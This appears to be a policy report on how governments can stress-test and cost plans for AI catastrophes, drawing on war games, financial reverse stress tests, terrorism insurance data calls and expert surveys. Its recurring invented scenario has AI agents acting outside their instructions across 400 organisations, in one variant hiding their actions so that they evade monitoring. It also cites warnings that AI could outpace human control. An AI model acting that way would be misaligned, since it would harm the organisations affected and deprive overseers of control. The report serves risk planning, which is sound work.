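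Two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third run, only one of the 12 players was a current or former government official, while in the fourth all 11 were. Analysts can notice a missing capability, but they cannot show how a particular department would behave. The researchers also made small changes to the script between runs, so differences between the groups may not be due to the players alone.

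The series had grown to 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on another ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic.

The players in Robot Insurgency had no response plan, and one of their main conclusions was that they needed one. The exercise was therefore not strictly a stress test. It is a good way to find out what a plan should contain, but it could not show whether an existing plan works. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players ready-made plans to critique or a way to identify the attacker quickly. Either change would bring the exercise much closer to a stress test.

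A ministry that already has a plan can start by testing it. It should invite the people with the real authority, including the duty officer and the person who manages the payment contract, and give them the plan but not the script. Observers record when each decision was due, when someone made it and whether that person had the power to do so. If the pass mark is a decision on the shutdown within two hours of the developer's offer, and the players are still looking for the right minister after three hours, the plan has failed. Observers should also record any decision the players made by ignoring the plan, because that part of the plan may be useless even if the exercise went well.

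### Starting from the failure

Bank supervisors and other financial regulators have written the most explicit instructions for reverse stress tests. Under the FCA's *Reverse stress testing* (2020), a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, certain British investment firms had to test their business plans "to failure". A firm had to:

1. identify a range of circumstances that would make its plan unviable;
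2. assess how likely they were;
3. take measures if the risk was unacceptably high, allowing for how much time it would have to react;
4. have its senior managers or governing body approve the results at least once a year.

According to an older guide on the FCA's website, the reverse test should build on and complement a firm's ordinary stress tests.

To apply the method to the invented agent failure, officials first have to define failure. Take a harsher version of the script in which all 400 customers lose their systems, and suppose the plan passes if every one has basic service again within 14 days. Restoring basic service is quicker than the full rebuild in the original script, and the government's response team can do it for 20 organisations a day:

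20 × 14 = 280 organisations

The breaking point is therefore 280. The plan works if the agents disable 280 organisations or fewer, and fails if they disable more. To pass with all 400, the team would have to work faster:

400 ÷ 14 ≈ 28.6, so at least 29 organisations a day

The plan would also pass if every customer could work by hand for the 20 days the team would need to finish at 20 a day. Or the government could prevent the problem by letting no more than 280 organisations depend on the same service.

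Next, officials look for circumstances that would lower the breaking point. If the team spends the first two days finding out who is affected, it has 12 left. It can then restore 240 organisations, and would need to restore 34 a day to reach all 400. If instead a quarter of its specialists cannot help because they rely on the same AI agents for their own work, the rate might drop to 15 a day and the breaking point to 210.

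The definition of failure matters as much as the speed of recovery. In the original script, 60 of the affected customers provide essential services. If the team helps organisations in no particular order, it will reach on average only 42 of the 60 in 14 days, leaving 18 essential services down. With a priority list, it could restore all 60 in three days. If the government cares mainly about essential services, it should write the list before it pays for a larger team. The baseline reviews that the European officials wanted are useful for the same reason.

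The FCA defined failure as the point when a firm can no longer do business because the market has lost confidence in it, and noted that this may happen well before the firm runs out of money. Public services can also fail early. A response team on schedule to finish on the fourteenth day is little help if hospitals start turning patients away on the fifth.

The financial procedure still requires a judgement about likelihood, which is the hardest part for AI. But officials can wait until they know the breaking point. They then only have to judge whether a single failure could plausibly disable more than 280 organisations, which is easier than estimating the probability of every possible AI failure. If one service already has 400 customers, the answer is probably yes.

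### Comparing plans without agreed probabilities

If a test shows that several plans have different weaknesses, officials have to choose between them. Robust decision making is a method for choosing under deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND researchers use it. They start with a plan, whereas analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the best policy. The researchers use scenario discovery to find what the plan's failures in simulation have in common. They then revise the plan, compare the costs of the alternatives and repeat the process until the decision-makers are satisfied.

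In 2007 they applied the method to a Southern California water agency's long-range plan, which had not considered climate change. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of 200 simulated cases. The high costs came when three conditions combined: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less water seeping into the ground, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the agency had expected.

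The agency could reduce failures without predicting which future was coming. If it kept the same plan but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and corrected course when the gap grew too large, the number of failures fell to about 30. It chose a version that also included more recycling and storage early on, which failed in 25 cases. These counts are not probabilities, because nobody had established that the 200 cases were equally likely. The original plan's 120 failures, for example, do not mean it had a 60% chance of failing.

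The researchers also studied a US government guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100% and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. Officials who test an AI plan should vary their assumptions about their own government in the same way. If ministers would probably rescue organisations that had failed to prepare, officials should include the cost of the rescue when they compare plans.

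No one has a reliable model of how a large AI failure would spread through a country, so a ministry may have to compare its options in a small table. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best available plan for that scenario. The invented losses below are in billions of pounds and include the cost of preparing, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | No major incident | Two-week outage | Lasting loss of control | Largest regret |
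|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 (0) | 10 (6) | 60 (45) | 45 |
| Incident team | 1 (1) | 4 (0) | 40 (25) | 25 |
| Isolation with manual fallback | 5 (5) | 6 (2) | 15 (0) | 5 |

In the two-week outage, for example, the incident team has the smallest loss, £4 billion. Doing nothing costs £10 billion, so its regret is £6 billion. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret would choose isolation with manual fallback, which means preparing to cut off the affected systems and run essential services by hand. This plan is the most expensive of the three if nothing happens, but it is never more than £5 billion worse than the best choice.

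The choice of plan depends on whether assessors include the third scenario, a lasting loss of control. If they exclude it as too far-fetched, the largest regrets are £6 billion for no preparation, £1 billion for the incident team and £5 billion for the fallback, so they would choose the incident team.

Regret also has the opposite weakness, because it gives a very unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one. Suppose only the first and third scenarios can happen. Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if the chance of the third is below about 5%, the incident team does between 5% and 14%, and the fallback does above that. If ministers think the chance is nearer 1%, they would need another reason to spend £5 billion, such as a belief that the country could not recover from a loss of £60 billion.

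Officials should therefore present both the regret table, which shows which plan avoids the worst mistake, and the thresholds of 5% and 14%, which show what ministers would have to believe to choose a different one. They should also look for a cheaper version of the winning plan. If the government could get most of the benefit of manual fallback for £2 billion by covering only the 60 essential services, the argument about probabilities would matter much less.

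### Signs of a bad test

Officials can usually tell from the paperwork whether a test was any good. If it had no pass mark, they can get almost any result they want. Suppose a plan in the table above passes a scenario when the loss is no more than £5 billion. The incident team then passes two scenarios and the fallback passes one. If the limit is £15 billion, the incident team still passes two but the fallback passes all three, so someone who sets the limit after seeing the losses can choose which plan does better.

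An exercise tests a plan only if its organisers can name a result that would have made them change the plan. A workshop in which officials discuss five futures and agree that they need to be more resilient may be worth holding, but it does not test a plan, so it should not count as evidence that the country is prepared.

In other tests, the players know the answer before they start. If an exercise were called Robot Insurgency, for example, they could work out from the invitation who was behind the attack. The problem is worse when the people who wrote the plan also write the script, because they tend to include the emergencies they have prepared for. Somebody who gains nothing if the plan passes should write the script, and the organisers should keep at least one event secret from everyone who worked on the plan.

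The most common fault may be that nobody has to act on the findings, as happened after some of Britain's pandemic exercises. "Improve coordination with AI developers" is a poor finding because no particular person can complete it. It would be better to write that the head of payments will get a 24-hour contact number from the supplier by 1 March, and that a colleague will call it one Sunday in April to check that someone answers.

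## Estimating losses and likelihoods for a scenario

Some fixes, such as adding a missing phone number, cost almost nothing, but a second payment route or a larger national response team costs millions of pounds a year. Before paying for either of these, a finance ministry will ask how large a loss it would prevent and how likely that loss is. Specialists disagree about whether anyone can usefully estimate these for an AI catastrophe, especially the likelihood.

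### The dispute over attaching numbers

The best argument against numerical estimates is that nobody can list all the possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem well, although it also proposes a way of making estimates. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage patients' livers, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs to treat, so the regulator only has to estimate a frequency. With advanced AI, some of the harms may be ones that no analyst has thought of. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, and an analyst who can list only some of them does not know how much to leave for the rest. A figure such as 0.4% may then reflect mainly what the analyst happened to imagine. Critics call this false precision, and it gets worse when the figure is copied from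 a technical annex into a minister's briefing without its caveats.

Ministers rely on estimates of likelihood and loss even when nobody writes them down, which is the best argument for stating them. Suppose a government refuses to spend £20 million a year on a measure that would certainly prevent a £10 billion loss. If it cares only about expected losses, it is acting as if the yearly chance of that loss were below 0.2%. Nobody can challenge that figure if it stays unstated. Estimates also help governments decide which risks to spend limited money on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an international risk management standard that advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

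The objection is very strong against a single probability for "AI catastrophe", because that phrase covers outcomes nobody has described, but it is weaker against an estimate for one detailed scenario. Once officials specify that 400 organisations lose their systems for up to 20 days, accountants can estimate the cost of the damage even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is. The US government has used this approach for terrorism for about a decade.

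### How the US costs attacks that have not happened

The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused insured losses of about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from their commercial policies. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage and commits the government to sharing very large losses.

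Insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but they had few large terrorist attacks to learn from. Since 2017 the Treasury has therefore required them to answer a yearly questionnaire, known as a data call, that includes a hypothetical attack. It works as follows:

1. The Federal Insurance Office, which is part of the Treasury, describes one attack in detail. The scenario has been new each year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.
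2. Each insurer works out which of its policies would have paid out on the day of the attack and estimates the total. Small insurers do not have to answer this question.
3. The insurer divides the loss among its customers, itself, the government and its reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.
4. An outside contractor collects the answers and removes the insurers' names, and the Treasury publishes the totals.

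The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* describes a hypothetical attack at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, June 10, 2025. Terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion is equivalent to 10 tons of TNT and badly damages everything within 500 metres, including eleven data centres and an energy substation. At the same moment, the terrorists use malware they had planted earlier to disable a large cloud provider throughout the United States. A quarter of the provider's services are back after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and all of them after a week.

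Insurers also receive assumptions about the casualties, such as that 40% of the insured workers inside the blast zone die. Each insurer has to work out how many of the workers it covers were in the zone, but it does not have to guess what share of them would be killed or disabled, or how quickly engineers could restore the cloud.

Their answers add up to about $14.6 billion, of which nearly $13 billion comes from cyber policies. The government would pay about $4.8 billion at first and later recover it through surcharges on commercial policyholders. The total for the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, was about $1.5 billion.

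The Ashburn total is a poor estimate of the damage the attack would do. It can be too high because each insurer must assume that the failed cloud provider is the one whose outage would cost that insurer most. If half the insurers choose one provider and half choose another, the total combines losses from two outages, although the scenario has only one. The total is also too low in other respects, because it leaves out lawsuits, regulatory fines, small insurers and uninsured losses, which can be most of the damage. The Federal Insurance Office cites estimates that WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in 2017, caused $4 billion of economic losses but only $60 million of insured ones.

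The data call also does not ask how likely the attack is. For that, the office uses a separate computer model of cyberattacks, which it runs 10,000 times for each type of attack. In one case, a ransomware worm spreads through a widely used operating system. The average insured loss is about $239 million a year, but the losses are very uneven:

| Chance of at least this loss in a year | Insured loss |
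|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 2% | none |
| 1% | $3.3 billion |
| 0.1% | $49.2 billion |

A minister who saw only the average might budget $239 million a year without knowing that a single bad year could cost 200 times as much. The probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, because too few worms like this have occurred to check a 1-in-1,000 estimate against history.

### The proposal to copy the data call for AI

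Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed in August that the US government run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. They note that war games about AI have produced useful lessons but no systematic estimates of losses. Insurers employ statisticians who can make such estimates, and have experience making them with their own money at stake.

The existing programme has a good record on participation and cost. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and it costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, excluding the insurers' own time. The U.S. Treasury estimates that larger insurers need about 90 hours to complete the full form. The method has also handled very large events. Carpenter and colleagues cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that released a significant amount of radioactive material and caused more than $240 billion in losses.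 That is over twice the programme's $100 billion annual limit on what insurers and the government together can owe.

A compulsory government exercise gives a much fuller picture of who would have to pay than the disaster scenarios that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, already runs. In 2023, 57 underwriting firms took part in the Lloyd's exercise, while a US government estimate suggests that more than 700 insurers took part in the 2017 data call.

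The proposal itself raises the main objection, which is that AI losses may be global and linked. A flaw that lets an AI agent into one organisation may let it into every organisation that uses the same software, whereas a bomb in Atlanta does not set off a bomb in Chicago. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in a comment to the Treasury that a single weakness found by AI could affect thousands of organisations at once. FDD considers it "structurally impossible" for private insurers to spread this kind of risk widely enough to be safe.

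Carpenter and colleagues reply that an AI catastrophe would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know how to cost, such as deaths from a pathogen or lost business from a cyberattack. They add that in late 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable, and that nobody will know whether the method works for AI without trying it. The first point is convincing for direct damage but doesn't address the links between losses, because an insurer looking only at its own policies cannot tell how many other firms will be waiting for the same repair teams.

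The Ashburn scenario suggests a partial solution. The Treasury gave every insurer the same timetable for restoring the cloud, so they all assumed the same delay and their answers were consistent with one another. An AI data call could likewise ask for losses under three shared timetables, such as one week, three weeks and two months. If losses rise much faster than the delay, the government knows that it should pay for faster recovery. But a mistake in a shared timetable affects every answer, so engineers who have restored real systems should set the timetables.

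An AI exercise would also need its own legal basis. Under the terrorism programme, an attack counts only if somebody committed it to coerce the public or the government. If an AI agent broke into other organisations while trying to finish a software task, that would not qualify. FDD similarly says that most cyber incidents probably could not be classed as terrorism. The existing programme expires at the end of 2027, although bills introduced in both houses of Congress in 2026 would extend it to 2034.

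Insurers' answers would be least useful for estimating losses in public services. Governments commonly bear their own losses instead of buying insurance, so the total might omit losses from a pensions ministry that failed to pay anyone for two weeks. Officials would have to ask public bodies for estimates on the same form.

### Counting events that nobody has seen

*Dark Speculation* provides the theory behind the proposal. It sorts catastrophes into three groups: observed, imagined but not observed, and unimagined. When a team writes a new scenario, it moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If the event later occurs, it joins the observed group.

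The paper describes losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If N catastrophes occur in a period and the first costs Z₁, the second Z₂ and so on, then:

Total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The expected yearly loss from a catastrophe is its yearly rate multiplied by the mean loss per event. A catastrophe with a rate of 1% a year and a mean loss of £10 billion has an expected loss of £100 million a year, although it causes no loss in about 99 years out of 100.

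For observed events, an analyst can estimate the rate by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and the mean loss by averaging the losses. Imagined events leave nothing to count. The paper's solution is to send each scenario to underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, and ask them for both figures. The full estimate is then:

Expected yearly loss = (observed rate × observed mean loss) + (imagined rate × imagined mean loss)

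Suppose there are three kinds of catastrophe, each with a yearly rate of 1% and a mean loss of £10 billion. One has happened before, and a scenario team has imagined the other two. The expected loss from all three is £300 million a year. An assessor who counts only the kind that has happened gets £100 million.

Some assessors will have thought about the imagined events anyway. If π is the share of the imagined risk that an assessor takes into account without a formal scenario, the assessor's error compared with the full estimate is:

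Error = (π − 1) × imagined rate × imagined mean loss

The two imagined kinds together account for £200 million a year in losses. The assessor's estimate is £200 million too low if π is zero and £150 million too low if π is a quarter. The paper concludes that scenario writing helps most at the start, before casual awareness of the risks has improved. Its rule is to stop when another scenario would cost more to write and underwrite than officials would gain from better estimates, new ways of limiting the harm and keeping their options open.

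The formula measures the error against the underwriters' own figures, so it cannot show that those figures are right. The paper allows for mistakes about the size of losses, but it assumes that they cancel out on average. If underwriters consistently overrate dramatic events, adding imagined events can make the estimate worse. For example, if the true rate for each of the two imagined kinds of event is 0.2%, the true expected loss is £140 million a year. The assessor who ignored them is wrong by £40 million, and the one who included them is wrong by £160 million.

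*Dark Speculation* recommends that one group write the scenarios and another price them. Writers have good reason to make a scenario severe, since a mild one makes a poor stress test. If they also set its probability, they may defend a figure that justifies their work. Suppose a team describes a catastrophe that costs £1 trillion. At a yearly probability of 1%, the scenario would add £10 billion a year to the estimate and outweigh everything else in it. Underwriters who had no part in writing it might decide that 0.001% is more realistic, which would cut its contribution to £10 million a year.

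Separating the two jobs removes a conflict of interest, but underwriters would still have to judge AI catastrophes without claims data. Their record on the terrorism programme helps little because its data call collects only losses. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. An AI data call could do this only if it also collected likelihoods, and nobody has shown that insurers would estimate those well.

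The model also treats catastrophes as independent, though the paper acknowledges that real ones may come in clusters, for example after attackers discover a new weakness. In the example above, links between the three kinds of catastrophe would leave the expected loss at £300 million a year, but they could make it far more likely that all three happen in the same year, at a loss of £30 billion. The chance of that is about one in a million if the three are independent, and 1% if one cause sets off all three. A government that looked only at the expected loss could not tell a series of manageable losses from one that might overwhelm it.

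Two further limits apply specifically to AI. A system with harmful goals might choose an action that no scenario describes, so the paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret. There will also always be scenarios that nobody has imagined. Even a very thorough estimate leaves these out, and a team that has written fifty scenarios may become too confident that it has covered everything.

### What 272 experts estimated

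A government that does not want to rely on insurers can ask AI specialists for estimates. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would continue as they were, then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

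With no new efforts, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was about 21% both for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, these two estimates fell to about 12%, but the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

These numbers are very high, but they are less informative than they seem, partly because the study counts both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths as catastrophes. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a $100 billion loss spread over five years would barely reduce it, while a million deaths would be a historic disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent and that different experts may have had different harms in mind. The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin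 at $100 billion. A failure of AI agents that caused £10 billion (roughly $13 billion) in losses would fall in that gap.

The sample may also have pushed the estimates up. The researchers invited 826 people directly or reached them through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI risks are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about them. Between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk, depending on how many claimed relevant knowledge. Of the whole sample, 79% came from Europe or North America. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

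Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the difference comes from stricter definitions, since one tournament required 800 million deaths. These figures don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the choice of participants. However, Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That margin is still wide for a budget decision, since it could mean the difference between a 2% risk and a 20% one.

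Officials should also avoid combining the estimates, because the same event could count under several headings. An AI-enabled cyberattack on the banks, for example, might fall under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and under weak security. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the estimate for the most likely risk, about 21%. The researchers did not ask for a combined figure and warn readers against inferring one.

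The five highest risks are almost tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale, so their order is little safer to use than the percentages. A ministry could reasonably conclude that experts worry more about weapons and cyberattacks than about most other AI risks, but not that experts rank these above the concentration of power, which scored 3.47. The study is most useful for deciding which scenarios to write next, and its percentages should not go into a cost-benefit calculation.

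### Costing the agent failure

Officials can do better with a single well-described event. In the harsher version of the agent failure, all 400 customers of a foreign developer lose their systems, and the government's response team restores 20 of them a day. The last group gets its systems back on day 20, and the average wait is 10.5 days. Suppose each day costs an organisation £2 million in lost work and emergency measures, and a full rebuild costs another £4 million:

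10.5 × £2 million + £4 million = £25 million for each organisation

400 × £25 million = £10 billion

The daily cost is a guess, but hospitals and councils could check it against past outages. Because the organisations wait for the same team, the total depends heavily on how many are affected:

| Organisations affected | Average wait | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.5 days | £15 million | £3 billion |
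| 400 | 10.5 days | £25 million | £10 billion |
| 800 | 20.5 days | £45 million | £36 billion |

Doubling the number of victims from 200 to 400 more than triples the loss, from £3 billion to £10 billion. An insurer that applied the smaller incident's loss of £15 million per victim to 400 victims would estimate £6 billion, which is £4 billion too low. The figures also leave out deaths, which officials should report separately so that ministers can see them.

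For the likelihood, probabilistic risk assessment offers an alternative to asking experts for one overall number. Nuclear engineers developed the method in the 1970s because they could not wait for reactor accidents to accumulate. They split an accident into steps, estimated the chance of each step given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results. For the agent failure, the assessment might look like this, with invented figures:

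| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from a service with 400 such customers act outside their instructions this year | 10% | 40% |
| Nobody stops them within 36 hours | 10% | 25% |
| All 400 customers lose their systems | 10% | 20% |
| **All three steps** | **0.1%** | **2%** |

The expected loss is therefore between £10 million and £200 million a year:

0.001 × £10 billion = £10 million

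0.02 × £10 billion = £200 million

Splitting the event into steps lets experts who disagree about the total find out which step they disagree about, though it doesn't produce new evidence and the range is still wide. Some of the steps can be investigated. The government could ask developers how quickly their monitoring has caught misbehaving agents and check how many customers let agents change staff accounts.

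Each estimate must take account of the steps before it, but people often forget to do this, a weakness of the method that matters a lot for AI. If an update makes the agents misbehave and also hide what they are doing, the chance that nobody stops them might be 80% instead of 25%. The high estimate for the whole event would then rise from 2% to 6.4%. The result also covers only this route to the failure. A criminal who took over the same service could cause the same losses, and that would need a separate calculation.

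### When to report a range, a ranking or no number

Officials should report a range when they can describe the event precisely and defend a low and a high figure for each step. Ministers should see the loss if the event happens, the range of likelihoods and the expected loss, in that order. For the agent failure, these are £10 billion, 0.1% to 2% a year, and £10 million to £200 million a year. Over five years, the likelihood is about 0.5% to 10%. That range covers three bands of the UK register, so a single score would hide most of the disagreement.

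Analysts should not replace the range with a central estimate unless they have a good reason for choosing one. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 2% is 1.05%, which gives an expected loss of £105 million. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 0.45% and gives £45 million. The choice of average could lead ministers to spend more than twice as much based on the same evidence.

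A range of likelihoods is often enough to make a decision. If a larger response team could restore 40 organisations a day instead of 20, the loss would fall from £10 billion to £6 billion, saving between £4 million and £80 million a year on average. The larger team is worth funding at £3 million a year and too expensive on these grounds at £100 million. At £20 million, it is worth funding if the scenario's annual likelihood is above 0.5%, so experts should spend their time judging whether it is.

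A ranking is better when the options depend on the same unknown likelihood. Suppose the government could buy independent monitoring that halves the chance of the event, for the same price as the larger team. Monitoring would cut the expected loss by 50% and the larger team would cut it by 40%, whether the event's likelihood is 0.1% or 2%. Officials can therefore tell ministers to buy the monitoring first without settling the likelihood. They should drop the ranking if it changes within the range of reasonable assumptions. For example, if the monitoring might reduce the chance by only a quarter, the order is no longer clear.

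Officials should give no likelihood when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, or when nobody can describe the outcome well enough to say whether it has happened. A lasting loss of control over AI systems currently meets both conditions. One expert might put the likelihood at 20% and another at one in a million, and they may be thinking of different events. Averaging the two estimates would give about 10%, which neither expert believes.

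Officials can give ministers a basis for a decision without estimating how likely the event is. They can explain what the scenario would do to essential services, at what point the existing plans would fail, and how likely the event would have to be for each measure to be worth its cost, such as the 14% threshold for manual fallback in the earlier comparison of plans.

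## Putting AI scenarios into the national assessment and keeping them current

A ministry can correct its own phone list, but it cannot order hospitals to keep paper records or make a foreign AI developer answer calls at night. To secure changes like these, it has to get its scenario into the national assessment, where ministers see it alongside floods and pandemics and a named department is responsible for it. Officials must then decide how to classify the risk, how many entries it needs, which department owns it, who may read the scenario and when to rewrite it.

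### Acute risk, chronic risk or aggravator

Assessors could list an AI failure on the risk register as an acute risk, with its own worst case and response plan, or list AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure. They can also treat AI as something that makes risks already on the register more likely or more harmful.

Treating AI as an aggravator takes the least work, because every existing risk already has a department and a plan. It suits criminals who use AI for attacks they would have attempted anyway. But the effect can disappear in the scoring. Suppose AI tools raise the chance of an attack on a water company from 10% to 20% and the likely cost from £300 million to £900 million:

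0.10 × £300 million = £30 million

0.20 × £900 million = £180 million

The expected loss is six times higher, but the risk stays in the same box because both likelihoods fall in the 5–25% band and both costs are in the hundreds of millions. Departments should therefore record the change in the estimates as well as the new score.

This approach also overlooks failures with a new cause. When agents lock staff out of 400 organisations, nobody has attacked, so AI has not made an existing attack worse. One answer, given in the UK Government's guide to the 2026 register, is that Britain prepares for consequences that many risks share, whatever the cause. For example, pensioners need money just as badly after a flood at the payment supplier as after an AI failure. But some decisions arise only with AI, such as whether to accept a shutdown that would halt work at hundreds of unaffected organisations.

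An AI failure should have its own acute entry if the cause changes what the government has to do. The agent failure qualifies because officials would need a contact at the developer, a way to help hospitals and payment systems in the same week, and someone with authority over the shutdown. A wave of more convincing scam emails would not qualify and can stay under fraud and cyberattack.

A sensible approach is to have two acute entries, one for a failure of AI agents across many organisations and one for a loss of control that the developer cannot end, and to cover deliberate misuse within the existing entries for attacks. A single entry for "AI catastrophe" would be too broad. It would combine a biological attack, a failed update and a lasting loss of control, which need different responders and have almost nothing in common that assessors could score. A separate entry for every AI danger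 would count some of them twice, since a biological attack planned with AI would already be covered as a biological attack.

### Where Britain has put AI

Britain has so far used the chronic and aggravating categories in public and kept its loss-of-control scenarios in a departmental register.

In July 2025 the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* included an entry on the use and capability of AI. It covers biased decisions, data poisoning, fraud, disinformation, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. It warns that progress may outpace safety measures but does not name loss of control. A diagram links AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Officials did not score the chronic risks for probability because they judged that method less effective for systemic, long-lasting problems. Instead, they held workshops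 about the future and mapped how the risks affect one another.

The analysis also gives organisations a procedure for writing their own scenarios. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short accounts of how they could combine. It keeps the most challenging one, traces its consequences from one to twenty years ahead, and lists what to change. In the worked example, AI-designed ransomware becomes more common while firms cannot hire enough security staff, leaving many open to attack. The procedure is a good way to find connections that specialists in one subject would miss. But the example contains no date, scale or plan, so a group would have to add all three before using it to test whether the plan would fail.

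In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) neither promised this nor ruled it out. He replied that the government kept all the register's risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the technology department's AI risk register covered the full range of AI risks to the country and included loss-of-control scenarios. So officials had written such scenarios, but local emergency planners and hospital managers could not read them in the National Risk Register, which is meant for their use.

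The next edition came out in July. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), it had seven new risks and dropped one, disruption to Russian gas supplies. The press release and the guide between them name eight additions:

- interference in democracy;
- cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems;
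- disruption of data infrastructure without an attack;
- a "digital resilience failure";
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system;
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

None of these is a failure of an AI system. The government cited the spread of AI as part of the background to the new cyber risks, which again makes AI an aggravator.

The entry closest to the agent failure is the digital resilience failure, which draws on the July 2024 outage that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Officials could add AI agents to that entry as another possible cause. But CrowdStrike's update did not keep altering records after it disabled the computers, so a plan based on that outage would not cover the hardest decisions in the agent failure.

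The data infrastructure entry is a worse fit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the entry's worst case as up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds in costs. The harsher agent failure would cost about £10 billion, at least ten times as much. Planners who relied on this entry would therefore prepare for far too small an event.

In October the government came closer to treating an AI failure as an acute event. The Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It also said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control over AI.

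On 29 November, AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day, and Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs. Their main conclusion, transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they "remain highly uncertain". They also reported evidence that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems.

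Officials cannot run an exercise on the trend the letter describes, but they could turn it into a harder version of the agent failure. Suppose an earlier AI system did most of the design work on the agents. When officials call on Sunday afternoon, the developer's engineers confirm that the agents are responsible but cannot explain why they acted as they did or promise that a shutdown will stop them.

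Britain's approach was reasonable in 2025, when officials had little evidence of AI agents attacking anyone unprompted. It is harder to defend after the incidents of summer 2026 and the institute's warning. The classified assessment may already contain an entry for an acute AI risk, since, according to the guide, the government does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive risks. But the 400 customers in the agent failure also need a plan, and most of them would not have access to that assessment.

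### Who owns the scenario

Britain's practice of assigning each risk to a lead department works well for floods. AI risks are harder to assign because the people who understand the technology do not run the services that would fail.

Responsibility has also moved. In March 2026, Kanishka Narayan was a junior minister in the technology department. He told Parliament in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress. By September he was AI minister and writing to Byrne from the Cabinet Office. The committee Byrne chairs now scrutinises a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced an AI Cabinet Committee chaired by Burnham. A reorganisation on this scale can easily leave a scenario's nominal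 owner without the staff or authority to act on it. The government should name a new owner for the AI risk register whenever responsibilities change.

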